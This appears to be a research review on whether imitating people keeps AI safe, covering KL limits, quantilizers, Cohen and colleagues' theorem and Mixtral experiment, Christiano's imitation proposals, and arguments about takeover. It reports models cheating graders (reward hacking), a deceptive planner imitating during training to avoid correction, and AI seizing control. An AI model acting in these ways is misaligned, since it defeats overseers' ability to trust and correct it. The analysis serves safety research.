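| 1 nat | 9.5% | 0.0003% |
| 4.6 nats (q = 0.01) | 38% | 0.01% |
| 10 nats | 76% | 2.2% |
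| 13.8 nats | 100% | 100% |

The difference arises because KL is an average. A system can follow the base policy almost everywhere and concentrate all of its allowed divergence on one event, while a quantilizer has a cap on every action. Averaging KL over tokens, which are the short pieces of text that a language model writes one at a time, can mislead even more. In a 1,000-token answer, a total of 14 nats is only 0.014 nats per token, which looks negligible.

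*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that when a penalty replaces the budget, the optimal policy is exactly the base policy β reweighted by reward. Its formula is π(x) ∝ β(x)exp(R(x)/λ), where R(x) is the reward for output x and λ is the strength of the penalty. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, uses the same formula to explain how errors in the reward affect the policy. If two outputs are equally likely under the base policy but the worse one's reward is higher by δ, the optimal policy makes the worse output e^(δ/λ) times as likely as the better one. With λ at 0.1, a one-point advantage makes the worse output about 22,000 times as likely.

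Raising λ helps, but it also reduces what the model gains from training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a coding experiment in which a model trained without a KL penalty learned to cheat the automatic grader in 49.8% of its attempts. A strong KL penalty reduced cheating to zero, but it also kept accuracy within three percentage points of the untrained model, eliminating most of the gain from reinforcement learning.

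A KL limit does give one firm guarantee, which is that the AI will never take an action to which the base policy gives zero probability. Any chance of taking such an action would make the KL divergence infinite, so no finite limit allows it. Other measures of distance can be worse. Under a limit on total variation, which adds up the absolute differences between probabilities, only the actions that maximise the reward become more likely. If the reward is flawed, those are the actions the limit was supposed to hold back.

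### When the base policy is a guess about people

A zero probability of harmful action is reassuring only if it is the real person's probability. In practice, the base policy is a learned predictor of people. In their reinforcement learning (RL) paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved that limiting departure from the predictor may not limit departure from the person.

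Suppose the town's engineer would never open the floodgates onto the next village. The predictor was trained on too few floods to rule this out, so it gives opening them a probability of 1 in 1,000. It's still an excellent predictor by the usual standard, because KL(engineer‖predictor) is only 0.001 nats. But a system that always opens the gates is 6.9 nats from the predictor and infinitely far from the engineer. Training a predictor makes the distance from the person to the predictor small, but safety depends on the distance from the finished system to the person, which can't be inferred from the first distance when both are measured by KL.

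The paper's main theorem shows that even an ideal predictor wouldn't solve this problem. The theorem assumes Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that no real computer can run. The method treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis and gives a program of n bits a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ.

For any program that predicts the engineer well, there is a second program that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then predicts actions that earn nearly the highest possible reward. The two agree on everything in the training data, so no amount of that data can lower the second program's weight relative to the first. The second program needs extra code only to recognise the event, state the reward and search for a policy that earns enough of it. If that code took 20 extra bits, the second program would keep about a millionth of the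 first one's weight, and a system could follow it for the rest of its life with a total divergence of about 13.9 nats. Real code would be longer and the divergence larger, but this total doesn't depend on how long the behaviour lasts or how much harm it does.

More training data barely helps. It can only reduce the number of simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event that still hasn't happened grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

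The theorem shows that a high-reward policy exists within a modest budget, but not that a particular system would find it. The danger also depends on the reward being so flawed that earning nearly all of it is bad for people, as it would be if the surest way to get a perfect score were to seize control of the scoring.

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, using Mixtral as both the student and the teacher's base policy. A second model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. They built the agent so that it couldn't exceed a fixed budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

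When allowed to diverge from Mixtral by 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. A silent teacher could get silence back from the student, which counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and short exchanges leave room for more of them. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. Once the conversation had settled into silence, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. When allowed 10 nats, the teacher used almost all of them trying to do the same and partly succeeded. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-3.5 chose the untrained teacher's conversations over the 20-nat teacher's 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat teacher's 84.7% of the time.

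Ten nats correspond to odds of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the real conversations behind Mixtral's training includes a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, an agent held within 10 nats of a model of people was still more than 10 nats from real people. In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, silent replies were about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, even though the average KL per token was lower.

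The experiment produced a rude teacher, which is far from a catastrophe, and it left one step of the theory untested. The proof relies on high-reward policies being simple because they maximise reward, but silence is simple whether or not it maximises reward. The experiment did show the step that matters most for a KL limit. A learned model of people will assign simple, inhuman behaviour a higher probability than people's actual behaviour warrants, and reinforcement learning can find that behaviour and make it routine.

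### From "wouldn't" to "mightn't"

The proposed replacement takes its cautious base policy from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. This policy assigns each action the lowest probability given by any model on the shortlist. If the true model of the engineer is on the shortlist, the cautious probability is never higher than the engineer's own. KL uses the logarithm of the system's probability divided by the base policy's, so a system's KL from the cautious policy is at least as large as its KL from the engineer. A system that stays within the KL budget for the cautious policy therefore also stays within it for the engineer, and will never open the gates if the engineer never would.

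Cohen and colleagues describe this as moving from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". An ordinary predictor gives a little probability to any action it can't rule out, and optimizing for reward can then increase that probability. The cautious policy removes it if even one credible model of the person rules the action out.

The repaired limit is at least as strict as one based on a perfect copy of the engineer, but it can still allow disastrous actions that the engineer would rarely take. If the engineer would take such an action once in a million times, and every model on the shortlist assigns it that probability, a budget of 14 nats is enough to make the action certain. If no action fits the budget, the system has to stop and, ideally, ask a person. Nobody yet knows how to compute the cautious policy for a large language model. A group of separately trained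 models could stand in for the shortlist, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the group covers every plausible view of the person. They expect the method to allow "decently-superhuman performance" at best.

Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models were trained with a KL limit, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that developers now sometimes leave it out, citing GLM-4.5 and Olmo. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead uses a reward model designed not to overrate unfamiliar answers. Language models trained with it did better without a KL penalty than with one, whereas the penalty still helped greatly with an ordinary reward model. This is good evidence about average quality, but it does not establish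 any limit on rare harms, because a cautious reward model can still be wrong about an answer it has never seen.

### The person behind the bound

Each of these limits is relative to how a particular person behaves. If the engineer would take a bribe on one contract in fifty, a perfect imitator would too. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make an action up to 100 times as likely as it is for the engineer, so it could take a bribe on every contract if corrupt contracts happened to score well. The theorems would hold in both cases, so they support a claim about safety only if someone separately shows that the engineer very rarely does harm.

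The bound in the theorem on online imitation is relative to what would have happened if the human demonstrator had acted the whole time. Safety may therefore be hard to show, because it depends on how the demonstrator would behave in the machine's position. If the demonstrator is an engineer and the system runs one town's pumps, thirty years of records give a fair idea. If the same system ran every flood barrier in the country, the bound would depend on how the engineer would behave with that much power, and there are no records of that.

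Like the safety claim for the copycat, the proofs cover only how often a system takes each action, not the reasoning behind it. If a system that follows the engineer's reasoning and one that runs an inhuman search give every flood plan the same probability, the KL divergence between them is zero, and all of these bounds are the same for both.

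## Can an imperfect imitation of a person be dangerous?

The safety argument for imitating a person holds only if the imitation is perfect. A real imitator can only approximate the person, and some measures of closeness that seem sensible select the wrong approximation.

### The robot that always fails

On Arbital, Christiano gives the example of a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds. In the other 5% of attempts, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failures.

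Anyone would want this robot to stack the blocks slowly, but slow stacking scores worse than failing as an imitation because the person never does it. The person fails 5% of the time, so if the robot always fails, KL(robot‖person) is ln(1/0.05), or about 3 nats. If the robot stacks slowly even once in a million attempts, the divergence is infinite, because the person's probability of stacking slowly is zero. A robot that minimises this divergence therefore fails every time.

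The table includes two other measures. For the last column, a judge sees a single attempt, which is equally likely to be the robot's or the person's, and guesses whose it was.

| What the robot does | KL(robot‖person) | Chance that robot and person do the same thing | How often the best judge guesses right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 3.0 nats | 5% | 97.5% |
| Fails 5% of the time, otherwise stacks slowly | infinite | 0.25% | 97.5% |
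| Always stacks slowly | infinite | 0% | 100% |

Always failing scores best on two measures and ties on the third. A judge who also had to say how sure they were would break the tie in favour of always failing. The reverse divergence, KL(person‖robot), is infinite whatever the robot does, because the person usually stacks quickly and the robot never can, so it can't rank the options.

Giving slow stacking a small probability doesn't help much either. Suppose the developers' model of the person gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. The closest imitation keeps the person's proportions among the things the robot can do. That means 50 failures for every slow success, so the robot still fails about 98% of the time.

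The robot that always fails keeps the copycat's promise, since the person sometimes fails too. But the robot always makes a mistake that the person makes only one time in twenty. This is harmless with blocks. But suppose the river town's engineer finds cracks in the floodgates by tapping them, and misses one in twenty. An AI with only a camera might be able to find the cracks through a slow survey, but the engineer would never carry out such a survey, so by the same measure the AI would imitate the engineer most closely by passing every cracked gate.

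Christiano concluded that imitation doesn't guarantee that "the agent won't do anything I wouldn't do", and that people shouldn't want such a guarantee, because in this case the right behaviour is something the person never does. The obvious alternative is to have the agent maximise something, such as a rater's score for how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. Christiano thought this sensible, but it brings back some of the problems imitation was supposed to avoid.

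The training method also affects which errors go unnoticed. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* compares two methods. In adversarial training, a second system tries to tell the imitator's answers from the person's. It will detect an imitator that can't solve Sudoku puzzles people always solve, but it may miss messages hidden in the imitator's versions of people's photos of cat drawings. In the other method, the imitator assigns probabilities to possible answers and is scored by the log of the probability it gave to the person's real answer. Hidden messages don't improve this score, because the person's photos have none. But developers can't tell from the score whether the imitation is good in absolute terms, and a behaviour that is easy to produce may be hard to assign probabilities to.

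### Meeting halfway

Christiano proposes fixing this by having the person work in a way the machine can copy. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes the idea as a game with three players. Hugh is the human overseer, Arthur is the AI learning the task, and Eva is another AI that guesses whether Hugh or Arthur made each attempt. Arthur knows nothing about the task and is trained only to pass as Hugh. Hugh must always complete the task but otherwise tries to pass as Arthur.

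Eva would soon learn that when the blocks are stacked quickly, Hugh did it, so Hugh would slow down to 10 seconds. Hugh would no longer let the pile collapse, so Arthur couldn't pass as Hugh by failing. Arthur would have to stack the blocks slowly, which it can do.

Arthur and Eva are rewarded only for how well they do in the guessing game, so all the effort to achieve anything in the world comes from Hugh. Christiano thought this made a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. Hugh is also very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva can recognise a catastrophe, it will treat one as evidence that Arthur acted, and Arthur will lose the round.

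Hugh needs to understand how Eva tells the two players apart. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives the example of a video game in which Hugh sometimes collects a star and the AI can't learn to. Eva may decide that any player who collects a star is human. An AI trained to satisfy this rule may chase stars and score very few points, even if it could have matched Hugh's score by other means. If Hugh can read the rule, he can stop collecting stars, and Eva has to find another rule. Hiding the difference is harder if the two players move through the game in different ways. Hugh might then give instructions such as "move to point X" and let an AI carry them out, so that the movements look less human.

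The finished system would carry out most of Arthur's actions at once, without involving Hugh. Occasionally it would pause before acting, and Hugh, without seeing Arthur's choice, would produce an alternative designed to pass as Arthur's. Eva would then guess which was which, and Arthur would gain a point for a wrong guess and lose one for a right guess. Arthur would choose every action as if this test were about to happen.

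The drawback is that Arthur can learn only what lies in the "intersection" of its abilities and Hugh's, which can be much less than either can do alone. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the intersection contains no way to move. More precisely, training fails if Eva can learn to sort the ways of doing a task into two groups, one containing only methods Arthur can't learn and the other only methods Hugh can't learn. Going further would take repeated rounds with AI help, as in iterated amplification, and Christiano was less sure that this would work here than with agents trained on approval. The game also doesn't solve the problem of hidden messages, because Arthur only has to match Hugh in ways that Eva can detect.

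Christiano noted that researchers already meet their systems halfway, though they don't call it that, by choosing tasks the systems can manage and demonstrating them in ways the systems can copy. He didn't expect the mismatch between people and machines to become radically harder to handle as AI improves.

An imitation of a person may not have to be very close to be safe. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy, favoured AI that learns from people how to reason, but he would have been much more sceptical if it had to imitate human judgement perfectly. He quotes Christiano's picture of the right behaviour as surrounded by "a massive crater of 'good enough' behaviors". A system anywhere in that crater will do things like ask the user what to do, and will eventually reach the right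 behaviour.

This argument is persuasive when a system has misunderstood what people want in some ordinary way. It is less persuasive if something inside the imitator controls which mistakes it makes.

### Does it take a planner to predict a planner?

Researchers at MIRI suspected that any good predictor of people would contain a planner. In *Possibility of act-based agents*, IssaRice quotes the premise that a predictor of consequentialists must be using "some kind of consequentialist machinery internally". A consequentialist here is anything that chooses actions for their expected results, as people do when they plan.

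Jessica Taylor, who designed the quantilizer, discussed this in 2016 with Christiano and others, partly paraphrasing Nate Soares of MIRI. A machine that predicts a person's plans well could do so by physically simulating the person, but that would take far too much computation. More plausibly, it works out what the person is trying to achieve and then plans towards the same goal itself. The developers then can't be confident in its predictions without understanding how it plans.

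Another participant thought this argument proved too much. A rough model of someone, far simpler than their brain, predicts most of what they do. A machine can learn to predict planners without a hand-built planner, just as it can learn to predict the weather without hand-built knowledge of the weather.

Taylor replied that much of human thinking consists of deciding what to think about next. To predict someone's answer to a complex mathematical question, a machine may have to split the question into parts and solve each one, and it will waste computation if it chooses the parts badly. This may not matter when the person thinks for a minute, since pattern recognition might be enough, but Taylor thought it clearly matters when the person thinks for two weeks. In that case the machine must be at least as good as the person at deciding what to think about, though its intermediate steps may look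 nothing like the person's.

Christiano thought the argument was mostly right. Predicting an intelligent agent can require solving any problem the agent can solve, so a proposal that needs only a predictor may be no easier or safer than building a general AI. A predictor found by brute-force search would probably still contain a planner, and the developers wouldn't know how it worked. But Christiano rejected the conclusion that researchers needed a correct theory of decision-making first. An AI that defers to people could start with the wrong theory and still end up with the right one. Christiano also wanted researchers to solve the problems of existing techniques before turning to those of future ones.

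The two largely agreed that the predictor would contain a planner. It was less clear whether developers had to understand planning to make the predictor safe. Taylor thought a very accurate predictor would be safe but a somewhat accurate one might not be, because it might be very good at planning and only mediocre at working out what people are planning for. It would then do well in training but occasionally produce a plan optimised for the wrong goal.

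For example, a predictor might learn from the engineer's plans for small streams, where the safest wall also happened to be the cheapest. If it modelled the engineer as wanting to save money, all its predictions in training would still be right. For a large river, it might then produce an ingenious plan that saves money but leaves half the town to flood. This is more worrying than the robot that drops its blocks, because the plan is competent and may be hard to recognise as a mistake. Taylor wasn't fully convinced by the argument and was trying to put it as strongly as possible. Someone replied in the discussion that a mistaken theory of decision-making would be a very mild failure, and that a design unable to cope with it would have no chance against a malicious failure.

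Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, has argued that training could favour a planner over an honest imitator. Kosoy treats the imitator as a learner that weighs hypotheses by how simple they are, within the limits of its computing power. Today's networks are too small to contain a full description of a human brain. Larger networks will be able to contain one, but the description will be so long that it starts with very little weight. A cleverer reasoner could get much of the same information from the rest of the world, for instance from how human brains evolved. If such a reasoner has a shorter description than the brain, the honest hypothesis starts with far less weight than the reasoner.

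That alone doesn't make the reasoner dangerous, since it might be a passive device for making inferences. Kosoy argues that the reasoner would have to be an agent with goals, because reasoning this sophisticated can't be fully separated from choosing actions. This step rests on Kosoy's own theory of learning agents and is the most disputable part of the argument. Kosoy expected the change to come before AI could do any task that needs such reasoning, but couldn't turn that into a concrete milestone. Kosoy thought the language models of the time hadn't reached that point.

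One commenter objected that speed may matter more than simplicity. There are many simple ways to plan using a lot of computation, but few that use only a little, and a network can do only a limited amount of computation for each answer. Kosoy replied that emulating a brain would already take so much computation that the planner would add little to the total. A penalty on slow hypotheses would have to be extreme to exclude the planner, and might then stop the system from learning at all.

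### Could an imitator cause human extinction?

Cohen and Hutter argued in AI Magazine in November 2025 that a system that gained total control over humanity and accepted human extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of anybody. No human has ever gained such control, and very few would accept extinction if they had. Cohen and Hutter think an advanced imitator will probably be a good one, so anyone who expects it to do these things needs a very careful argument. They examine six such arguments and reject them all. Some of their replies, like this basic argument, require a very accurate imitator, while others would also apply to a less accurate one.

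The imitator's accuracy matters most in the reply to David Krueger's "Simplicity of Optimality" argument. Krueger argues that "do X in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "do X as a person would". If the people in the training data did X very well, the imitator might learn the simpler idea, and the best possible way to do X might involve seizing every available resource. Cohen and Hutter answer that no human action has ever been optimal in that sense. Even people who make ever smaller computer chips don't take over the world to make sure they succeed. A predictor also has to fit all of its data, so it would be odd for it to predict human behaviour in most situations and optimal behaviour in a few. They expect an advanced learner to detect the difference and correct itself, though a weaker learner might not.

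In the writer Gwern Branwen's "Character Destiny" argument, which comes from a short story, an imitator of human text concludes that its recent outputs belong to a story about a superintelligent AI, and continues the story by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter think this would happen only if somebody set it up. Even then, the imitator would write what a human author would write, and human authors don't know how to take over the world. They can describe a character doing it, but connecting their keyboard to the internet wouldn't make the character's plan work. This reply also depends on the imitator being accurate enough to copy the author's limits along with the author's style.

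In Yudkowsky's "Rational Subroutine" argument, which is close to the one Taylor discussed, an imitator that can simulate a person working towards a goal contains a part that can pursue goals, and that part may find that controlling people is the best way to reach its goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that people plan fairly well but a bit lazily, so an accurate imitator has no use for a planner that would use every resource it could reach. Their other reply doesn't depend on the imitation being accurate. A planning routine takes a goal, a set of possible actions and an account of their effects, and returns a plan. When imitating someone who wants to manufacture computers, it might return the keystrokes for certain emails and bank payments, but those keystrokes are only numbers in memory, and the routine has no way to send the emails.

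The second reply doesn't apply to Taylor's scenario, because nothing has to escape from the imitator. If the town has connected the system to its email and bank account, any plan it makes for the wrong goal goes out as an ordinary, mistaken prediction of what the engineer would do, so the town is safe only if the prediction is accurate.

Another of Yudkowsky's arguments, the "Attention Director", concerns the part of a predictor that decides which thoughts are worth thinking, with the goal of predicting accurately. He argues that this part will try to gain control over humanity, because control makes almost any goal easier to reach. Cohen and Hutter reply that it could model the effects of its choices in two ways. In the simpler model, a choice affects only the computation that leads to the next prediction. In the more complicated one, a choice also changes the state of a particular computer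 on Earth, and through it the rest of the world. Everything that has happened to the predictor fits the simpler model, so they argue that it has no reason to adopt the complicated one.

A planner needs a more complex picture of the world than a predictor does, even though the predictor has to know a great deal about Earth to predict people, and the computer is on Earth. The planner has to compare the action it will take with others it won't. A description of Earth, however detailed, includes only the actions the planner takes, so the effects of the others have to be added. This argument doesn't require an accurate imitator, but it does assume that the part directing attention does so only for the prediction being made.

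The "Deceptive Alignment" argument, adapted from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and others, is that a planner inside a neural network might imitate people during training to avoid being changed, then pursue its own goals once the network is in use. Cohen and Hutter point out that the 2019 paper's examples concern reinforcement learning. They also doubt that such a planner would come to believe it lives in a world that continues after the next adjustment to the network, because that belief wouldn't improve its predictions.

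Cohen and Hutter's more technical reply is that the planner couldn't protect itself from training. Some part of the network has to work out what a person would do, and during training the planner's only useful job is to approve the result. A component that always approved would do this just as well, so training should replace the planner or put its parameters to better use. The planner can't prevent this because its only real choice is whether to approve, which gives it almost no control over how thousands or millions of parameters change. If the planner and the imitating part share parameters, Cohen and Hutter expect the planner's abilities to fade, much as a network trained on images and sound would get worse at sound if training continued on images alone.

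The argument doesn't require the imitator to be accurate yet, but it does require training to keep removing whatever doesn't improve accuracy. Cohen and Hutter say the argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. It seems weakest for a planner that does improve predictions in training and goes wrong only on unfamiliar problems, which is also the case where Taylor's worry is strongest.

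The strangest of the six is Christiano's "Cartesian Demon" argument, which he considers only possibly correct. A good predictor has to consider many complicated explanations of its data. One is that intelligent beings in a simulated universe are broadcasting the data, hoping that a predictor will take them seriously. They send out accurate human behaviour until they can gain influence over our world by making a well-timed "mistake". Because they can't see our world, they have to pick at random from important, exploitable worlds, and their pick happens to match ours.

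Cohen and Hutter reply that a simpler explanation is always available, in which the data come from a random important and exploitable world and nobody is broadcasting them. Adding the beings makes the explanation more complex without making it easier to specify where in the world the data come from, since the beings would have to choose the same place by luck. And if the explanation with the beings were simpler, we ought to believe it about our own lives. This reply doesn't require the imitator to be accurate, only to prefer simple explanations. It is harder to apply to Kosoy's argument, because Kosoy's agent is supposed to infer facts about the human brain that would otherwise take a long description. Whether the agent can be dropped there too depends on whether such inference can be done without one.

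Cohen and Hutter make a good case that extinction would be a surprising result of training a system purely to imitate people. They want regulators to treat imitators differently from reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term. Their conclusion doesn't cover smaller disasters. If a system trained to imitate an engineer approved every cracked floodgate in the country, it would be a bad imitation, but the basic argument doesn't make this failure nearly as surprising as an imitator taking over the world.

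### An exact copy of an unsafe person

A perfect imitation of a person is as safe as that person would be in the same situation, which may be one no person has ever faced. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai notes that machine learning systems tend to go wrong on inputs unlike their training data and on inputs designed to fool them, and sees no reason to think that human values are different. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a description of a human as "a really badly designed AI" that has passed certain tests on a very narrow range of inputs.

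Dai's example is a computer game that has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. Would it be wrong to shut the game down? Would it help to save it first, even with no plan to restart it? What if another copy of the game, with identical creatures, is running on the same machine? Leaving the game running isn't a safe default either, because if there is nothing wrong with shutting it down, running it could waste resources that might do a lot of good elsewhere. Most people have no clear intuition about these questions, and a perfect copy of the engineer would be as unsure as the engineer.

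Dai made this point in reply to someone who trusted instinct more than reflection. A theory of society might imply that you should kill a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, while you would instinctively feel that you shouldn't. Dai accepted that reflection often goes wrong, but argued that instincts, too, were formed in a narrow range of situations. Dai suggested treating each as a check on the other.

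Dai proposed relying on idealised humans in AI design. An idealised human might be a complete emulation of someone's brain, living with others in a safe, familiar and supportive virtual environment. Nobody could manipulate these people from outside, and they wouldn't have to face strange situations before they were ready. An AI's ultimate goal could be to do whatever such people would agree on after long reflection.

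Nobody has the computing power to run these idealised humans, so Dai would give the AI a hint that, for now, it can best serve this goal by imitating actual humans or inferring what they value. If the actual humans later became corrupted, the AI might by then be capable enough to stop relying on them and work out directly what the idealised humans would want.

One commenter said they would often trust real people facing a difficult situation more than idealised people reasoning about it from a distance. Christiano replied that the idealised people could choose any experience they thought they needed. But the idealisation could also distort their judgement. They might conclude that they were in a simulation and act differently, or look after their own interests rather than those of the real people they represent.

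Christiano also pointed out that iterated amplification uses people in two roles. Some teach the system how to reason, and developers can select them, train them, and limit what they see. Others are the users the system is supposed to help, and developers can't replace them with better people. Christiano's suggestions for protecting users included building AI that is better at helping them work out what they really want, and changing institutions so that users' values are less likely to be corrupted.

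Dai's proposal makes human imitation an optional resource rather than a required bottleneck, since the AI learns from people only as long as that serves its goal. This would let the AI recover if the people it learned from went wrong. But if it misjudged what idealised people would want, it could also stop listening to people who were right.

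## What abilities are lost when every step must be one a person would take?

A safe design protects people only if developers use it, and they may not if a more dangerous design does the same work much better. In *Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas* (2019), Dai grants that human imitations are probably easier to make safe than AI agents with goals of their own. Dai argues that they would still struggle to compete, because they can be faster and cheaper than people but not smarter.

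Speed and low price matter a lot. An imitation of the river town's engineer that ran 100 times as fast would do a year's work in under four days, and the council could run a thousand of them. But if the engineer could never have worked out how the river will behave after a new bridge is built, a faster copy may not work it out either.

### Modelling a whole person to run a pump

Dai pointed out another disadvantage in a discussion with a defender of human imitation. An AI that pursues a goal needs to model people only as closely as the goal requires, while an imitator has to model them in detail whatever the task is. A control program for the town's pumps needs a model of water and pipes. An imitation of the engineer running the pumps also has to predict when the engineer would misread a dial, or when a photograph would remind the engineer of an old flood. Dai didn't see how developers could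 make the imitator focus on the engineer's values and strategic thinking and ignore the quirks. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because modelling irrelevant details doesn't raise the system's score. Dai therefore feared that developers could build a dangerous agent before they had an imitation good enough to help prevent it.

The defender replied that an imitator only has to model people in the situations they will actually face. An imitator asked whether anything in a video looks suspicious needn't work out what the person it imitates would do as head of a spy agency. By contrast, an agent that chooses between plans has to predict how people would respond to each one, including those it rejects. To take over the world, it would have to understand how people reason about threats and how to get past their suspicions.

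The defender conceded that reinforcement learning needs far less intelligence and data than imitation does for chess, and somewhat less for driving. Dai added that reinforcement learning had reached human level in multiplayer video games before imitation did. The defender answered that an agent in those games practises against copies of itself, which gives it a model of the other players with almost no extra effort. It wouldn't have that help against people in a very different position from its own.

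Both seem right, but about different tasks. Imitating a person sacrifices little extra ability when the task is mostly about people, but a lot when it is mostly about pumps.

### The Ramanujan question

An imitator may be unable to gain some abilities, whatever resources it has. The usual example is the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. According to Quanta Magazine's *Srinivasa Ramanujan Was a Genius. Math Is Still Catching Up* (2024), he produced thousands of surprising results, often without proof, and liked to say that the gods had given them to him. It is unclear whether HCH, the tree of people who pass each other written sub-questions, could have reached the same results if nobody in it had Ramanujan's talent.

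Rafael Harth's *Intuition* quotes a version of this problem from the alignment researcher Rohin Shah. In it, Ramanujan hears a hard puzzle, decides at once that the answer must be a continued fraction, asks himself which one, and the answer comes to him. Shah remarked that this "does not sound very decomposable".

The puzzle concerns a street with houses numbered from 1 to m. Which house n has the property that the numbers to its left add up to the same total as the numbers to its right? The left side adds up to n(n − 1)/2 and the right side to m(m + 1)/2 − n(n + 1)/2. Setting them equal gives n² = m(m + 1)/2, which can be rearranged as

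(2m + 1)² − 2(2n)² = 1.

This is a case of Pell's equation, x² − 2y² = 1. Its solutions are the top and bottom of certain fractions close to √2, such as 3/2, 17/12, 99/70 and 577/408. These fractions all come from cutting short the continued fraction 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)). For example, 17/12 gives house 6 in a street of 8, where the house numbers on either side of it add up to 15, and 577/408 gives house 204 in a street of 288.

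Ramanujan's flash of insight looks less mysterious when its steps are written out. A commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* thought that an experienced mathematician could spot Pell's equation within a minute, and the step from there to continued fractions is standard. The commenter also cited the mathematician Berndt, who has proved all 3,542 theorems in the notebooks Ramanujan kept before going to Cambridge and is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step. Ramanujan's famous remark that 1729 is the smallest number expressible as a sum of two cubes in two different ways was already in a notebook. The commenter concluded that anyone who can imitate today's best mathematicians should be able to imitate Ramanujan.

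This doesn't refute Harth's argument, which doesn't depend on flashes of genius. In Harth's view, all thinking is made of steps, called primitives, whose workings are hidden from the thinker. Most people who see 5 × 8 think of 40 without knowing how, and people catch a ball without knowing how they predict where it will land. A tree can split a problem into primitives but can't split the primitives themselves, so the people in it must either use the primitives they already have or acquire new ones. Acquiring new ones takes talent and long experience, perhaps thousands of hours. However large the tree is, no copy in it has more than fifteen minutes to learn. The developers can start with an expert, but the tree can't add much to the expert's stock of primitives.

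This seems to be the best form of the objection. The tree lacks skills that take years to build and that nobody available to imitate already has.

The gap would matter even if the tree only oversaw other systems. Christiano hoped that HCH could learn everything known to any AI it supervised, and one such AI might be a theorem prover that reasoned like Ramanujan. The post on Ramanujan concedes that explicit steps are enough to check such results, since mathematicians have verified most of Ramanujan's, but questions whether they are enough to find them. One commenter suggested that the tree could examine the prover's internals, learn why its guesses succeed, and then reason the same way.

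The difficulty is how much computation oversight requires. Christiano assumed that overseeing a computation takes only a fixed multiple of its budget. If the multiple is 10, a computation of a million steps needs ten million steps of oversight. The commenter thought the work of untangling an opaque program could easily grow faster than that. If it grew with the square of the program's budget, the same computation would need a trillion steps of oversight. Another commenter proposed a weaker rule, under which the tree rejects anything it can't understand within its budget. That would keep the oversight sound, but the developers might have to do without the prover.

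### Experiments with people who see only a part

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment from late 2018 in which each player spent ten minutes on a programming problem, then passed the code and notes to someone who had never seen the problem. The groups solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

A player recalled sometimes opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and in a few cases needing the whole ten minutes just to read the problem and what others had tried. Progress came when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Shah had guessed in advance that one of the harder problems would take more than 50 times as long as it would take one person, or about 1,500 turns. He later said that he would have been much more optimistic about thirty-minute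 turns. One of the organisers thought little could be concluded, because the choice of problems, the teams or the software might have been at fault.

A later experiment by the research organisation Ought (2020) produced clearer numbers. It tested whether people could judge an argument if each of them saw only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then defended the claim, true or false, with quotations from the review, either directly or through a layer of sub-claims. A second expert added quotations against each step. At least four judges, none of whom had read the review, then estimated how likely each step was to hold. If they found any step too weak, the whole claim counted as false.

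The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the judges accepted.

| What the judges could use | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Sub-claims and quotations, one step per judge | 91% | 42% | 69% |

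These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose how to combine the judges' estimates, and how high a step had to score, after seeing the results and separately for each row. That alone raised the accuracy of judges with no evidence to 55%, compared with about 50% for rejecting every claim. With two other reasonable settings, accuracy in the last row falls to 59% or 55%. Ought also reports that it can't tell from the data whether adding sub-claims made a real difference.

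The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The quotations in its favour called them "rich kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as an insult to immature adults. Anyone who read the whole review would know they were adults, since one, for instance, is a college graduate. But the clues were scattered, and the second expert couldn't fit them into a quotation of 200 characters. Under one of the looser settings, the judges wrongly accepted nine claims, and in eight of those cases they hadn't noticed that essential evidence was missing. They also rejected twelve true claims, half of them because the evidence was indirect or ambiguous. For example, one reviewer made a film sound good over a whole paragraph without praising it in any single sentence.

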